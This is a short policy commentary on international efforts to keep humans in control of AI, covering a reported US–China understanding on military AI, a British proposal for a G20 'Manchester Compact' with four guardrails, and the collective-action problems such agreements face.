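In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the remark after the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Rivals can share a narrow prohibition like this one. But neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

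The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement on 30 November. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, with the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
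- Developers report incidents quickly and are open with governments and the public about risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain is seeking this agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense if a country fears that restraining itself alone would put it at a disadvantage, but no country will act if each waits for the others.

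In December, Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that the British effort needs the United States and China to take part. Olson's theory gives some reason for hope, because two countries with very large stakes can agree more easily than two hundred with small ones. But each also hopes to gain from getting ahead of the other, which Olson's problem of sharing a burden leaves out.

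Countries can promise to keep humans in control without agreeing on what AI should be used for, so the promise requires much less agreement than a common plan. They would still need a way to check that everyone kept it. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.
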